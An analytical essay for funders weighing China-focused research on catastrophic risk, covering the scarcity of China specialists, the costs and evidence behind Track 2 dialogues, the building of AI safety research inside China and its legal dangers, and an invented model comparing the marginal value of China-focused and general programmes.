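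A field of 700 people can still have almost nobody working on a particular danger, so their narrower counts are more useful to a funder. They knew of about 20 people who studied the Chinese army and perhaps five who studied Chinese nuclear policy. Three worked on Chinese biotechnology, none of them from the perspective of catastrophic biological risk.

Schneider and Prasad compared China research with the nearly 6,000 economists they estimate contribute to debate on American monetary policy. But a comparison with economics can't show that China is more neglected than other countries. Russia has about seven times as many stockpiled warheads as China, and India has more people than China and a nuclear-armed rival next door. American colleges had about 46,000 enrolments in Chinese in 2021, according to the Modern Language Association, compared with about 18,000 in Russian and far fewer in Hindi.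 By that measure India is the most neglected of the three, though a researcher can learn much more in English about India than about China or Russia.

Schneider and Prasad also remarked that India, Japan, Germany and Britain have even fewer China analysts than the United States. This is a reason to reconsider where a China programme should hire. Another specialist might add more in Delhi than in Washington, especially if India's government has few people to ask when a crisis with China begins.

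*We interviewed 15 China-focused researchers on how to do good research* (2022) notes that 80,000 Hours asked for China specialists but not for America specialists. A fair explanation is that English-speaking researchers already know a good deal about America. A foundation in Shanghai could reasonably have the opposite priority.

### Whether more research would change anything

One reader of Schneider and Prasad's post suspected that the median think-tank paper has about zero impact, and that even the average effect on policy might be negligible. A low median wouldn't matter much if a few papers had a large effect. But the post mostly describes successes, and a funder also needs to know how many equally careful projects achieved nothing.

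Schneider roughly estimated an 80 to 90% chance that Western-funded research can influence policy towards China, a 75 to 90% chance that more money would improve the research, and a 40 to 60% chance that better policy could materially reduce the risk. Multiplying these gives a 24 to 49% chance that such research can help at all. The chance that a particular grant helps is much lower.

A longtime CIA analyst of China who read the post thought even these odds were far too high. The analyst believed that a lack of understanding adds little to the risk of war, because interests, ideology and material power drive most decisions. The analyst still favoured funding better public research because it costs so little compared with military spending.

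Research on China can correct serious mistakes. Schneider and Prasad credit CSET, the technology think tank whose staff later worked on the chip controls, with correcting a claim in Pentagon speeches that overstated China's spending on AI about a hundredfold. But better knowledge of China can also help the United States compete with it more effectively. A funder who thinks the chip controls made the world safer will also count them in CSET's favor, while one who thinks they provoked Beijing may count them against CSET.

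### What the money can buy

The cost of dialogues given below comes from *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* (2024) by Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The other costs come from Schneider and Prasad.

| Use | Rough cost | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More entry-level analysts | $10 million over two years for about 50 extra jobs, or $200,000 each | Few permanent jobs afterwards |
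| A central archive of Chinese government documents, with translation | A few million dollars | Shrinking access to sources |
| A new research centre | At least $3 million a year for three years | Competition with existing centres for attention and staff |
| One session of a Track 2 dialogue | $100,000 to $300,000 | Weak evidence of results |
| Safety research inside China | No reliable estimate | The law, and danger to the researchers |

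Nearly all of the 15 researchers thought Mandarin was important, but they disagreed on how much a researcher needs. A historian must read it well, while an anthropologist must be able to talk to people in it. Most of them worked at universities in western Europe and came from the interviewers' own networks, so other specialists might give different advice.

Schneider and Prasad wanted to build a translation tool for government documents. General language models can now do much of that work cheaply, but a translator still has to notice ambiguous words such as *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". One interviewee skims machine translations and uses subject knowledge to spot mistakes. A funder could therefore spend less on translation software and more on people who know which documents to read.

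Collecting documents has become more urgent. *Researching China in Hard Times* describes foreign scholars losing access even to basic government statistics and Chinese journals. An archive would help later researchers, whatever their views of the Chinese government.

Some projects don't need new research. One interviewee who advises politicians mostly relies on what established scholars have already published. The Effective Altruism Forum's *China* page includes a long reading list on China and AI, updated in August 2025. An organisation that needs a sound paragraph on Chinese AI law could pay a specialist for a day's review instead of hiring one.

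### Track 2 dialogues as an investment

Founders Pledge has funded several unofficial US-China dialogues. It gave or advised on $100,000 each for talks organised by Carnegie China and AI talks at Brookings, €115,000 for a session on AI and biology, and $200,000 for talks on nuclear risks. Its study describes seven ways dialogues might help, including exchanging information, solving technical problems and maintaining communication in a crisis.

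The best example from recent US-China relations dates from 2020, when some Chinese officers feared that America was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials passed on this fear through unofficial dialogues. The warning reached the Pentagon, whose leaders then called their Chinese counterparts to say no attack was coming. If this account is right, an inexpensive meeting helped clear up a dangerous misunderstanding. The account rests on one person's memory, though, and the warning might have reached the Pentagon another way.

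Older evidence comes from Pugwash, a series of conferences that brought together Soviet and Western scientists during the Cold War. In the talks that led to the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, the Soviet side objected to foreign inspectors. Pugwash scientists proposed sealed instruments that could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The treaty didn't use them, but officials credited the idea with moving the talks forward.

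Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge study, thinks the strongest argument for dialogues is that they can raise an issue with officials in a closed society, where foreign charities can't easily fund campaigners. He admits he has only partly tested the seven theories. He also cites a statistical study in which official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when combined with unofficial talks. He gives that figure little weight, because governments may allow unofficial talks mainly when a conflict is already easier to settle.

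*Track 2 Dialogues*, an independent review by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), found similar gaps in the evidence from long-running conflicts between ethnic, religious and other identity groups. Most participants came to understand the other side better, but some studies found that these gains faded after people went home. The evidence that ideas from the dialogues reached official negotiations came mostly from single cases. A participant close to the government can carry a message further, but may be less free to think critically.

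None of that evidence concerns talks between American and Chinese AI experts, who may have less personal hostility to overcome. A better evaluation is hard to design. A reader of Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* pointed out that dialogues are rare, nobody can assign them at random, and the same political conditions affect both the talks and the conflict.

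To learn more than whether participants enjoyed a meeting, a funder could ask the organisers to write down before each session what they expect participants to learn and which officials will hear about it, then check six months later whether this happened. Ruhl recommends asking for evidence behind claims about secret capabilities, avoiding topics that could spread dangerous knowledge, and keeping governments informed. Travel approvals for Chinese AI staff are another problem because they let officials in Beijing decide which experts attend a meeting abroad.

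### Building safety research inside China

Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer in China, posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* on LessWrong in April 2023, complaining that effective altruists had spent more than five years trying to build an AI safety field in the country and that no field existed. Lao Mein knew of only one technical group working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Its founder paid for everything himself because he couldn't work out how to get Western funding.

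Critics replied that the post contained almost no evidence and was unfair to local organisers, since effective altruism had also been small in America five years earlier. One of them had given a Chinese magazine an interview on AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat. Lao Mein agreed that people in China were receptive to AI safety, but said colleagues wanted well-paid jobs in the field and had no interest in a Western moral movement.

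The field has changed a lot since Lao Mein named only one significant group, Anyuan, known in English as Concordia AI. Concordia's 2025 review of the field found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year. State-backed laboratories and some companies now pay for safety work too, so a foreign grant for another academic paper would probably add less than it would have in 2023.

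The law also restricts what foreigners can fund. Since 2017 a foreign non-profit has had to either register an office with the police, under a Chinese sponsor, or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner that files them with the police. A Chinese organisation may not take money from a foreign non-profit that has done neither. Other rules cover exchanges between universities and scientific institutes, so a joint university project may be easier than a grant. India also makes its charities get official permission to receive foreign money, so China isn't unique in this.

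Funding research in China can put people in danger even when the grant is legal. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, a phrase that officials can interpret broadly. That March the police detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and released the last of them only in 2025. A World Bank blog on fieldwork mentions outside academics who were arrested for starting research, and growing suspicion of foreign organisations. The risk is also much greater for someone with family in China than for a funder in London.

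For these reasons the Chinese partner should decide whether the risk is worth taking, and a funder should never press for a public logo or a joint press release. Often the safest way to help is without sending money. For example, a foreign laboratory can publish a good test for dangerous abilities, with instructions in Chinese, for anyone to download. Sharing training methods requires more care, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. People who think a Chinese lead would be disastrous will therefore be more willing to share tests than training methods.

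### When a China programme beats a general one

Suppose a funder wants to reduce one catastrophic risk. General work on that risk receives $200 million a year and China-focused work receives $20 million. Each doubling of a budget achieves the same amount, so each extra dollar achieves less as a field grows.

In this invented example, doubling the general budget would remove 4% of the risk that doesn't involve China but only 2% of the risk that does, because Chinese institutions adopt fewer of the results. Doubling the China budget would remove 1% of the risk that involves China and none of the rest. These numbers assume that China work is much harder than general work.

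| Share of the risk that runs through China | Total risk removed by $1 million of general work | Total risk removed by $1 million of China work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.026% | 0.014% |
| 33% | 0.024% | 0.023% |
| 50% | 0.022% | 0.035% |
| 70% | 0.019% | 0.049% |

The China programme is better than general work once about a third of the risk involves China. Although its work is harder, it can still be the better choice because it starts with a tenth of the money. On these assumptions, it could be better for preventing a great-power war, while general work would be better for preventing laboratory accidents, because China probably accounts for a smaller share of that risk.

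The example also suggests that, if half of the risk involves China, the first $13 million or so of new money should go to the China programme. That would raise its budget to about $33 million, at which point an extra dollar would do equal good in either field. After that, the programme should get about one in every seven new dollars.

A modest chance of harm can cancel the advantage of China work. If that work had a 20% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected benefit would fall by 40%. It would then be no better than general work if half of the risk runs through China. The work could backfire if, for example, a dialogue spread false information or a report persuaded officials to race.

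The same calculation can favor India over China. Suppose only 5% of the risk depends on India, but India-focused work receives just $1 million a year and is as hard as China-focused work. The first extra $1 million would then do more good if spent on India, because it would double a small budget. But a field that small may have nobody ready to hire, so the money might first have to pay for training.

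The effect of doubling the China budget is the estimate most likely to be wrong, because nobody has measured it. Schneider and Prasad proposed surveying the whole field by counting the analysts, asking policymakers what they can't find out, and studying how America built up its expertise on the Soviet Union after 1948, when the CIA had only 12 Russian speakers. They estimated that a thorough survey would cost about $1 million and that a narrower one would take one person six months. A funder considering a programme of $10 million or more should probably pay for the survey first.
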